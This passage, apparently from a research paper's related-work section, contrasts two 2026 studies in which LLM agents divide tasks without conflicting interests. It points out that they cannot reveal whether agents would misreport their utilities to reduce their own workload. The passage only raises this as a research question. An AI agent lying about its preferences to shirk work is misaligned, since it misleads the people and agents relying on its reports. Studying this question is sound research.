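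In other studies of task division, the agents have no conflict of interest. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents on a grid decide who travels to which goal, but all the agents in a dispute receive the same payoff, which depends on when the last of them finishes. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), three agents allocate ten tasks to maximise the value to the team. An agent in either study would gain nothing by misreporting its utilities. These studies can show whether agents find an efficient joint plan, but not whether they would report honestly when a lie would reduce their own share of the work.
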